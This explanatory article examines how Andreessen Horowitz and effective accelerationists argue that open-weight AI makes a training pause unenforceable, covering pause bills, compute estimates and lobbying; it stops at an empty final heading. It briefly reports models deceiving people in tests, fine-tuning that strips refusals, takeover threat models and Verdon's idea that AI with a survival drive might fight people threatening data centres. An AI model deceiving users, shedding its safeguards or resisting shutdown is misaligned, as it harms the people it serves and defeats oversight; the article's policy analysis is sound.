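# Andreessen Horowitz, Effective Accelerationism and Open-Source AI as an Obstacle to a Pause

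## What a pause would stop and what open weights release

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. It may last a few months or have no fixed end. The investor Marc Andreessen, his firm Andreessen Horowitz and the effective accelerationism movement argue that a pause is futile because capable models are already on computers around the world, beyond the reach of any government. Supporters answer that they want to stop the training of the next, more capable models, which only a few companies can train.

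Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that popularized the web, and co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how governments regulate them. In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay arguing against restricting AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023. His co-founder goes by Bayeslord.

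### What the pause proposals ask for

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted the laboratories to use it to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not pause quickly, and no leading laboratory did.

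"More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to turn into a rule, since nobody can measure a model's power before it exists. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed using training compute instead. This is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though the institute named none. It said that people could keep using systems already on the market and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It also admitted that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months, so the six months looks more like a starting point for negotiation than a plan. The letter barely addresses published models. Its closest reference is a request for systems that could help "track model leaks".

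Three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and carries prison terms. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

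The ban would stop anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Casar also pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models already deceive people in some tests, so this clause could cover systems well short of superintelligence.

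The pause would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and clear rules, so its length would depend on how fast an administration fills the offices. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before development and win approval before public deployment. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill may never become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

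Neither the announcement from Sanders's office nor Roll Call's report mentions open weights, the published parameters of a model, but some of the sponsors' language would still affect them. The ban applies to anyone who would "develop or deploy" a forbidden system. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a different Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, counts the release of an open-source system as deployment. If Sanders and Casar use "deploy" the same way, a laboratory would need the new department's approval to publish the weights of an advanced model. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, also counts as superintelligence a system that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would most affect models that anyone is free to modify. The department would also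 supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do only if it could find every copy.

### What is in the file

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. When training ends, the developer saves these numbers in files.

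A company that keeps those files private sells access to them. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, describes how someone using ChatGPT or Claude sends a prompt and sees the response the company returns. The company can log the prompt, refuse it, close the account or withdraw the model. A company that releases open weights puts the files online for anyone to download, normally with a description of the network's layout, the table used to split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a licence.

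Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold the training data and the full training code. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball therefore distinguishes an open-weights release, which makes the parameters available, from an open-source release, which adds the associated code and training data under a recognised open-source licence. Everyday usage is looser, and a16z and e/acc often write "open source" when they mean open weights.

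Anyone who has the files can copy the model and run it on their own machines, with no connection to the developer. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour. They can also distil it, which means training another model on its answers to many thousands of questions. People distil closed models too, but the company that serves a closed model can spot the traffic and cut it off, while a developer can't monitor copies running on other people's machines.

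Fine-tuning matters for safety because a model's refusals are stored in the same weights as the rest of its behavior. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that removing them takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models. The developer cannot undo these changes. It can fix a flaw in a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights, deleting its own page or releasing a safer version leaves downloaded copies unchanged, and people can keep using the flawed model for as long as they want.

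### Running a model and training one

Using a model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it. Kimi K2, for example, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. It is a predecessor of Kimi K3, which figures in more recent disputes. Anyone can download its files, which take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive, but running it is harder. Moonshot's deployment guide gives a minimum of 16 data-centre chips of the Nvidia H200 class for full-length inputs. A company or a university can rent those by the hour, and hobbyists can run compressed versions on smaller machines, with some loss of speed and quality.

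Two rules of thumb give the scale of the difference. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, which for Kimi K2 makes

2 × 32 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 operations.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, because the computer must run the model forwards and then work backwards to find how each number should change. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the main run took about

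6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

The training run therefore takes as much computation as about 46 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. This figure leaves out the failed runs and experiments that come before a successful one, so it understates what a laboratory needs. All the world's users together may well use more computation running a popular model than its developer used to train it. But each user needs only enough hardware for their own share, while the developer has to assemble enough for the whole training run, normally thousands of chips working together for weeks.

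Training Kimi K2 took 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the 10^25 at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin. Moonshot could still have trained it under that pause, and a laboratory could train a similar model.

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* why he had changed his mind about sharing AI openly. In 2016 he had objected to OpenAI's original plan to do so because he and others expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy be "their own frontier lab". Instead, he wrote, holders of open weights can use a model but not improve it. This is slightly overstated, since fine-tuning can make a model considerably better at a chosen task, and companies build products on open models for that reason. But his point holds for general advances on the best existing systems,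 which a pause is meant to prevent, because those still take large amounts of computing power that downloading the weights does not provide.

### Use, release and training

A government could try to stop people from using models already released, stop developers from releasing new weights, or stop laboratories from training more capable models. Published weights hinder these aims to very different degrees.

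A ban on use, which the Future of Life Institute did not ask for, would have to reach every machine that holds a copy. Child sexual abuse imagery, already illegal in many countries, shows how hard that would be. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such imagery. It found that offenders favour open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where there is hardly any chance to moderate or detect what they make. A state could still press the cloud companies that host open models for customers, and most businesses would comply, so a ban would have some effect, though least on the people who most worry its drafters.

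A ban on new releases is easier to enforce because it applies to an identifiable developer, who at present is the only one deciding whether to publish. Under the 2025 evaluation bill, according to LegisLetter, the developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying it, including as open source, or face a penalty of a million dollars a day. Such a law would not affect weights already in circulation, and Washington could not easily apply it to the Chinese laboratories. By Astral Codex Ten's account, these make the best open models, which are about six months behind the closed frontier. A model released in one country can spread to every other. This is also the ban that worries the industry. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies behind an open letter of July 2026 that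 defends open weights. Under a ban on open releases, a laboratory could still train a model, use it and sell access to it.

The 2023 letter asked for a ban on training more capable models, and the Sanders-Casar pause would impose one. Such a ban would fall on the few organisations that can assemble enough chips. Its supporters want governments to track those chips, and the Future of Life Institute called for oversight of "large pools of computational capability". Anyone with a copy of Kimi K2 could keep using it during the ban, but the copy would not give them a more capable successor. Another weakness is that a country that has not agreed to the ban could carry on training. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

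Open weights can still weaken a training ban. If lawmakers limit the number of computing operations used to train a model, they must decide whether the count for a fine-tuned version of a published model includes the operations used to train the original. If the count restarts at zero, developers could take the largest open model available and improve it in a series of runs, each under the limit.

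## The accelerationist case that a pause is unenforceable and undesirable

In June 2023, less than three months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, a16z published Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. It addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. In discussing it, he argues that nobody can stop AI, in response to people who would "ban AI now" to keep it from criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

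### Math and code

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. AI is "math and code", which anyone can get, whereas plutonium is a physical material that is hard to come by.
2. The knowledge is already public. Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, books, papers and videos, and good open-source implementations appear every day.
3. To stop AI, a government would therefore have to monitor and control all computers and seize "rogue GPUs", the chips that train and run models.
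4. A government with those powers would leave no free society for the ban to protect.
5. So governments should not ban AI. They should punish people who misuse it and use AI to defend against them.

Andreessen's argument is weakest in the move from step 2 to step 3. A frontier training run needs chips, which courses and published code don't provide. A government that wanted to halt only those runs would therefore have to watch data centres, which is intrusive but far less so than watching every laptop. This makes the argument much better against a ban on using AI than against the pause the 2023 letter asked for. In their main reply, supporters of a pause compare chips to plutonium, as a physical input that governments can control.

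Instead of a pause, Andreessen would enforce existing laws against hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons, and add new ones only if someone finds a bad use they don't cover. To prevent such crimes, he proposes cryptographic signatures to show that a video is genuine, and AI tools for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists. This is more convincing for cyberattacks than for bioweapons. A software company can send out a patch within hours, while a vaccine takes months to test, make and distribute even if AI designs it in an afternoon. Andreessen does not explain why defenders would keep up in biology.

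Andreessen calls the idea of AI takeover a "category error". Evolution primed animals to fight for survival, he writes, but AI is a machine that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the people who fear takeover offer no testable hypothesis. But a system can pursue an objective without being alive, as a chess program does when it plays to win. People who worry about takeover need only suppose that a capable system pursues an objective its makers did not intend. The rest of Andreessen's case depends on dismissing this possibility, because punishing misuse assumes that whoever holds the AI controls it. If a model were dangerous on its own, distributing more copies would increase the danger, and there would be nobody to prosecute.

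### China, cartels and lost lives

Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of global AI a greater danger than any of the five fears. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI purely as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that model along with its 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps. He wants the West to drive AI into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can" and win the race, as he says Ronald Reagan won the first Cold War. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it has much less force against a pause that China also keeps.

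Andreessen also distrusts the motives behind calls for regulation. He borrows an economists' analogy from Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear an AI disaster, while the bootleggers are companies that would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open source could not challenge (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks are now much larger. His essay ends with a plan, summarised in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, to let open-source AI spread freely and deny large companies government protection from competition.

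Andreessen concedes that impugning people's motives does not answer their arguments. His suspicion of financial motives would also apply to him, since he says anyone who earns a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger, and a16z makes money when AI companies grow. His prediction that regulation will protect large incumbents is still worth taking seriously. Licensing does tend to favour firms that can afford lawyers, and the charters in the Sanders-Casar bill could well have that effect. A plain halt to the largest training runs, however, would restrict the leading laboratories and leave a start-up with a small model alone.

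In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them. The causes of death he expects AI to fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also names the Precautionary Principle as an enemy and blames it for holding back nuclear power. The principle holds that a technology's promoters should show it is safe before using it widely. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignores or belittles evidence of the harm technologies have done.

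A rough calculation shows how much the claim about lives can support. About 150,000 people die every day. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI will eventually prevent all of these deaths, and that a six-month pause delays this by six months. The pause then costs

150,000 × 183 ≈ 27 million lives.

Twenty-seven million is roughly 0.33 per cent of the 8.2 billion or so people alive today, so a pause that cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.33 percentage points would, on average, save more lives than it lost. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and thinks six months of safety work would halve it, should favour the pause. Andreessen reaches the opposite conclusion because he puts the risk near zero, and his charge of murder depends on his being right that an AI takeover is so unlikely.

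### What effective accelerationism adds

The first two "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto are the Twitter accounts of Verdon and Bayeslord. Unlike the manifesto, Verdon's 2022 post *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written as beff, starts from thermodynamics. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life and intelligence grew out of this tendency, and that capitalism is a form of intelligence that carries it further. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed it up. A reader objected under the post with the example of a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because her decaying body will feed younger living things. The objection is sound, since we can't infer what is good from a physical tendency.

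Verdon's argument against central control does not depend on the physics. Regulators, he writes, use simple models of a system too chaotic for anyone to predict. They see only part of it, and their information loses accuracy as it passes up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance would not help, because they would still have to simplify the system into terms that people can understand. And if someone corrupts the centre, the whole structure is compromised.

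To make the system easier to control, regulators suppress variance, meaning the range of different things that people and firms try. Verdon thinks this is fatal to progress and cites a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which a simple model of a market can illustrate. Let firms of type i have a share xᵢ of the market and grow at the rate fᵢ, and let f̄ be the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain share:

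rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

The average growth rate then changes at the rate

Σ fᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄²,

which is the variance of the growth rates. If half the market grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6, the average starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If the halves grow at 0 and 8 per cent, the average starts at the same level and rises four times as fast. If all firms are alike, it does not rise at all.

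The model assumes that failures shrink and disappear while everyone else carries on, so the theorem does not cover what supporters of a pause fear, a failure that nobody survives. The physicist Steve Hsu, who largely shares Verdon's views, raised this with him in 2026 on Hsu's podcast, Manifold. Hsu suggested that the other side would welcome variance as long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs come from the extremes too. That may hold for an economy that is heavily regulated throughout, but a limit on the largest training runs would leave people free to experiment with smaller models, medicine, energy and nearly everything else.

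Verdon has also softened his view of central control. He told Hsu's co-interviewer that he used to want pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is important. He said the top should send few instructions down because little information reaches it, and gave the example of the Federal Reserve, which sets one number and leaves the rest to companies. A compute threshold is also one number, but Verdon did not conclude that it would fit his principle. He allowed that some regulation of AI might be possible, but said that no existing proposal had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation for now. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's notes, reports that he had accepted in that earlier debate with Leahy, an AI safety advocate, that a ban on some technologies might be justified.

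His main concern now is power. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead of others could predict and dominate them. He calls open source an imperfect way to narrow the gap, and he wants to keep AI laboratories separate from the state so that no government controls a single all-powerful system. He would extend the First Amendment to "synthetic speech" and add a Second Amendment for computing power, so that citizens could own AI as some Americans own guns, partly as a check on government. He said not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but the gap should be smaller than it is.

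Open weights would give him only part of this, since citizens would still rely on large laboratories for each new model. If the laboratories stopped publishing, the gap would open again.

Verdon and Andreessen also disagree about AI itself. Andreessen writes that AI has no goals and that people will always be its masters. Verdon says that today's systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but that this could change. If it did, he says, people who threaten to destroy data centres would provoke the war they fear. In the 2022 notes he declares no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to spread to the stars in other forms. A reader who cares most about human survival could accept Andreessen's reasons for speeding up AI development but be alarmed by Verdon's.

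In March 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon argued for going as fast as possible. Buterin argued for "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration), which favours progress but with enough care to avoid concentrating power or losing control of AI. They disagreed about whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether slowing AI is realistic or desirable, and how open source affects who benefits. Both camps fear concentrated power, so that fear can't settle whether to slow down. Buterin's side also fears losing control of AI, a reason for caution that Verdon's side mostly rejects.

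### Andreessen Horowitz on pausing in 2026

The firm has kept making this argument. In January 2026 it re-released a 2023 conversation in which Andreessen defends his essay. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of its crypto arm, hosted the Buterin debate, which the firm re-released in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Lazzarin has also recorded an episode with Theo Jaffee called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

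In February, Ben Horowitz was asked about a pause on Peter Diamandis's podcast and said "I think impossible" (Moonshots, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026). He saw no leverage that would produce a global halt, especially with models already on people's laptops. Those models matter little to a halt in training, so his argument depends mostly on the lack of leverage. He also saw what he called a real danger that an attempted pause would not stop AI but would slow the United States enough to put it well behind China. He said whoever builds AI will have a lot of control over how society works.

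Horowitz's example was an order from the end of the Biden administration which, he said, barred the sale of even one GPU without government approval. He exaggerated, since the January 2025 rule covered exports of advanced chips, not every sale. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Horowitz said such a rule would not stop AI, but would slow it in the United States to an "extremely material" degree. He therefore accepts that control over chips can hold back AI development, at least in the country that imposes it.

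He also described telling a Biden official that regulating AI models means regulating math. He said the official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz called restricting knowledge dangerous and pointed out that it had failed, since the Soviet Union got the bomb's design anyway. Soviet spies did get the design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. This fits Andreessen's own contrast between ideas that spread and materials that are hard to get.

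### If AI is like air

"AI is like air", Andreessen writes, and "it will be everywhere". Yet he also wants the United States to win a race for AI, and no country can win a race for something everyone has. He could reply that general knowledge and older models spread everywhere while the newest models stay scarce, so countries compete over those and over how fast they put them to use. That would preserve his argument about China, but he could no longer claim that AI is too abundant to control at the frontier, where a pause would apply. The essay's plan has a related problem, since open-source AI that spreads freely will reach China too.

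The warning about a cartel is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a pause is unenforceable. A cartel lasts only if the law can keep competitors out, and governments that can keep start-ups and open-source developers out of AI can restrict AI.

Accelerationists can reasonably reply, as Horowitz nearly does, that a law can bind some people and miss others. An American start-up will obey because it has an address, a bank account and investors who won't fund an illegal product. A laboratory in another country or a criminal with a downloaded model may not obey. The same rule can therefore protect large American companies from small American rivals and still fail to stop AI worldwide. This reasoning can also defend Verdon, who says that nobody has the power to stop progress yet campaigns hard against regulation. His positions are consistent if progress is certain to happen somewhere but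 not necessarily in the United States.

The reply makes the position consistent but narrows it to a case against a pause that binds one country and leaves its rivals free. To oppose an agreement between the United States and China, accelerationists would also have to claim that no such agreement is possible or that it would not hold. Horowitz assumes that none is possible. Verdon predicts that both countries would continue developing AI in secret because there is "too much upside". The temptation is real, but whether they gave in would also depend on whether each could catch the other cheating, and Verdon does not discuss inspection.

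To show that governments cannot enforce a pause, accelerationists have to show that someone beyond the reach of those who agreed to it could train frontier models soon enough to defeat the pause's purpose. This could be a country that refuses to join or a laboratory with a hidden stock of chips. The argument does not depend on whether AI is good or bad, so someone who fears AI could accept all of it.

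To show that governments should not enforce a pause, accelerationists need to weigh benefits against risks. Their argument holds only if faster AI would bring large gains, the danger from AI is small or a pause would do little to reduce it, and the enforcers are at least as great a threat as AI. When one of Diamandis's co-hosts said that no mechanism could stop AI, another made a point of this kind. He answered that there are ways to do it and imagined chips that spy on other chips and bounties for reporting forbidden algorithms, but he called such a society pathological.

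Verdon's worst case also bears on whether governments should try to enforce a pause. He imagines a world government that takes over the best laboratories, persuades people that they can't be trusted with AI, and then uses its own system to manufacture their consent. It would have to control "every ounce of compute", and he doubts that anyone could, because "there's always gonna be a rebellious group somewhere". If he is right about the rebels, the monopoly he fears would be incomplete. A pause could still be both unenforceable and undesirable if a government failed to stop AI and did serious damage trying, as governments have with drugs. How likely that is depends on how much surveillance it takes to find a large training run, which neither Andreessen nor Verdon tries to estimate.

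## Andreessen Horowitz's campaign for open weights, and whether openness speeds AI up

In Washington and the state capitals, a16z has mostly campaigned for the freedom to publish model weights, a narrower goal than Andreessen's 2023 essay argued for. It tells lawmakers to regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it. That rule would exclude a pause without mentioning one, since a pause limits development.

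### What the firm asked for

In October 2023 Andreessen told a Senate forum on AI that open-source development should stay unregulated. In December his partner Martin Casado addressed another Senate forum, this one on doomsday scenarios. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he complained that people who predict human extinction offer little or no data, and warned that their alarm could lead to rules that hold back useful AI.

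The firm then fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) explain why a16z's policy staff objected to it. The bill would have required developers to protect their models against misuse and harmful modification, and to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. A company that hosts its own model can do both, but one that has published the weights has little control over what others do with them. Ramaswamy and Perault therefore object that these duties would fall hardest on open-source developers. They are right about that, but a supporter of the bill could answer that a developer who can't control a dangerous model shouldn't publish it.

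Also in 2024, a16z sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was reviewing open weights for President Biden. His executive order had warned that people could strip the safeguards from published models. The agency looked at "marginal risk", meaning the harm that open release adds to what closed models already make possible. It recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. The administration later also left open weights out of its export rule. By September 2025 the firm was arguing more generally that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development, a position that *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) presents as serving the interests of start-ups.

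### The "black box" claim

The campaign's case for open weights relied on the false claim that AI models are no longer black boxes. Researchers call models black boxes because nobody can tell from the weights why a model gives a particular answer. In 2023 a16z wrote to Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm repeated this to the UK Parliament, and Casado made the same claim at the Senate forum. If it were true, anyone could inspect a model before its release and learn what it might do, so there would be much less reason to worry about publishing it.

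*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* collects the replies to the statement. It is an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team studying the inner workings of models, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that the statement was false. Casado admitted as much when pressed. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen outsiders who signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares know of no correction sent to either government.

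Interpretability research, which tries to explain how AI models work internally, has had some successes. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce showed why a small model rated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Its researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron, and had used a second AI to summarise the results in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would be trivial to find.

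AI models are still mostly black boxes in 2026. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* summarises a New York Times report on researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere who struggle to map even small parts of their models. One DeepMind lead had become disillusioned with a popular technique after working on it for a year.

Transluce ran its demonstration on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. Outsiders could not have done the same with a closed model. Open weights help people study AI, and a16z could have made that point without claiming that this research was complete.

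### From "cannot be stopped" to "America must lead"

Andreessen's essay already contained the argument about China, but he gave at least as much weight to the claim that nobody could stop AI. Ramaswamy and Perault, writing in April 2026, deal with that claim in one sentence: "The choice isn’t whether open source AI will exist." They see the choice as whether Americans or others build the models that everyone else builds on. They argue that if Chinese models become the default, the United States will lose influence over the values in AI systems.

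They report that 80 per cent of developers who work with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 per cent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. Both claims are probably too broad. According to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the dispute, the 80 per cent refers to American open-source start-ups that pitched to a16z. The 30 per cent comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, so it leaves out people who use a chatbot directly. Chinese companies do lead in open models, though. By January 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

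The newer argument also asks more of the government. Andreessen wanted it to stay out of the way. Ramaswamy and Perault want it to buy open-source AI, pay for research on it and provide computing power. The firm had already asked for a national cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips in a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100, the cluster would reach the threshold of the Sanders-Casar pause in

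10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. Many researchers and start-ups would share the machine, so perhaps none of them would ever have all of it for a month. But the firm is asking taxpayers to build the kind of facility that a government enforcing a pause would have to watch.

Ramaswamy and Perault partly blame American policymakers for China's lead. They write that talk of licences and bans after ChatGPT's release "likely cast a shadow over open source development" and slowed American work on it. That fits Horowitz's view that regulation can slow AI in the country that adopts it.

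This change of argument makes a pause harder to defend. If inspectors can find large training runs, someone who says that AI cannot be stopped has to concede, but someone who says that America must lead can still object. Even if China joined the pause, part of that objection would remain, because Chinese models would be ahead among open-source models when it began. American laboratories could catch up during the pause, though, by openly releasing models they have already trained.

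### Leading the Future

The firm's founders have put money behind the campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a new $100 million political network created to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it sees as holding the industry back. The network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, about two thirds of the total, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given nearly all the rest. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) put the whole network, including its affiliated groups, at more than $140 million.

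The network's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent more than $8.1 million, and Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the network spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network had just over $20 million left.

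It had largely avoided close races by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much voters disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also counted the cryptocurrency industry's groups and found that most of the two industries' combined money in competitive races had backed losers.

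A member of Congress who considers sponsoring a pause still has reason to fear a few million dollars of hostile advertising, though that fear should be smaller after November. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million on the other side, in support of Bores. It wants stronger safeguards, which fall far short of a pause.

### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the main threat to open weights came from the Trump administration's worries about China. In July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which Huxiu describes as the first Chinese model to pass Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a leading coding leaderboard. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models. He threatened sanctions, trade blacklisting and a requirement that American companies disclose their use of Chinese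 models, according to Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026). A Moonshot executive denied the charge and said K3's gains came from the company's own architecture. The White House was divided, since its AI adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open weights.

Three days after Bessent's remarks, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and a16z were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google signed after the first day, and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. Anthropic is not on it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

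The signatories concede his point, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

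A laboratory could give trusted defenders access to a closed model without publishing it, but closed models may refuse defensive work because it often looks like an attack. Huxiu reports that Chinese open models have completed defensive tasks that American closed models could not. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which should know what defenders need, both signed. The argument is therefore a good one for cyberattacks, but it applies to existing models. It isn't a reason to train stronger ones, because a pause that held would also stop the attackers' models from improving.

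The letter's comparison with open-source software, where openness has often improved security, is weaker. Nobody can read billions of parameters the way programmers read source code, line by line. Huxiu's commentator notes that the signatories have therefore swapped "transparent, so safe" for "testable, so safe". The new claim is more modest than what a16z told Biden, but outsiders can test an open model thoroughly and still miss what it does in a situation they did not think of.

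The letter mentions neither China nor a pause, but its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". A limit on training compute would be such a restriction for any open model whose training would exceed the limit. The signatories also want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and they defend distillation as a normal technique while accepting narrower legal remedies against unlawful copying. In a separate letter of 22 July, 179 start-ups said that nearly half the start-ups in a survey had built products directly on Chinese open models and that a general ban would put many out of business.

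### Who gains from open weights

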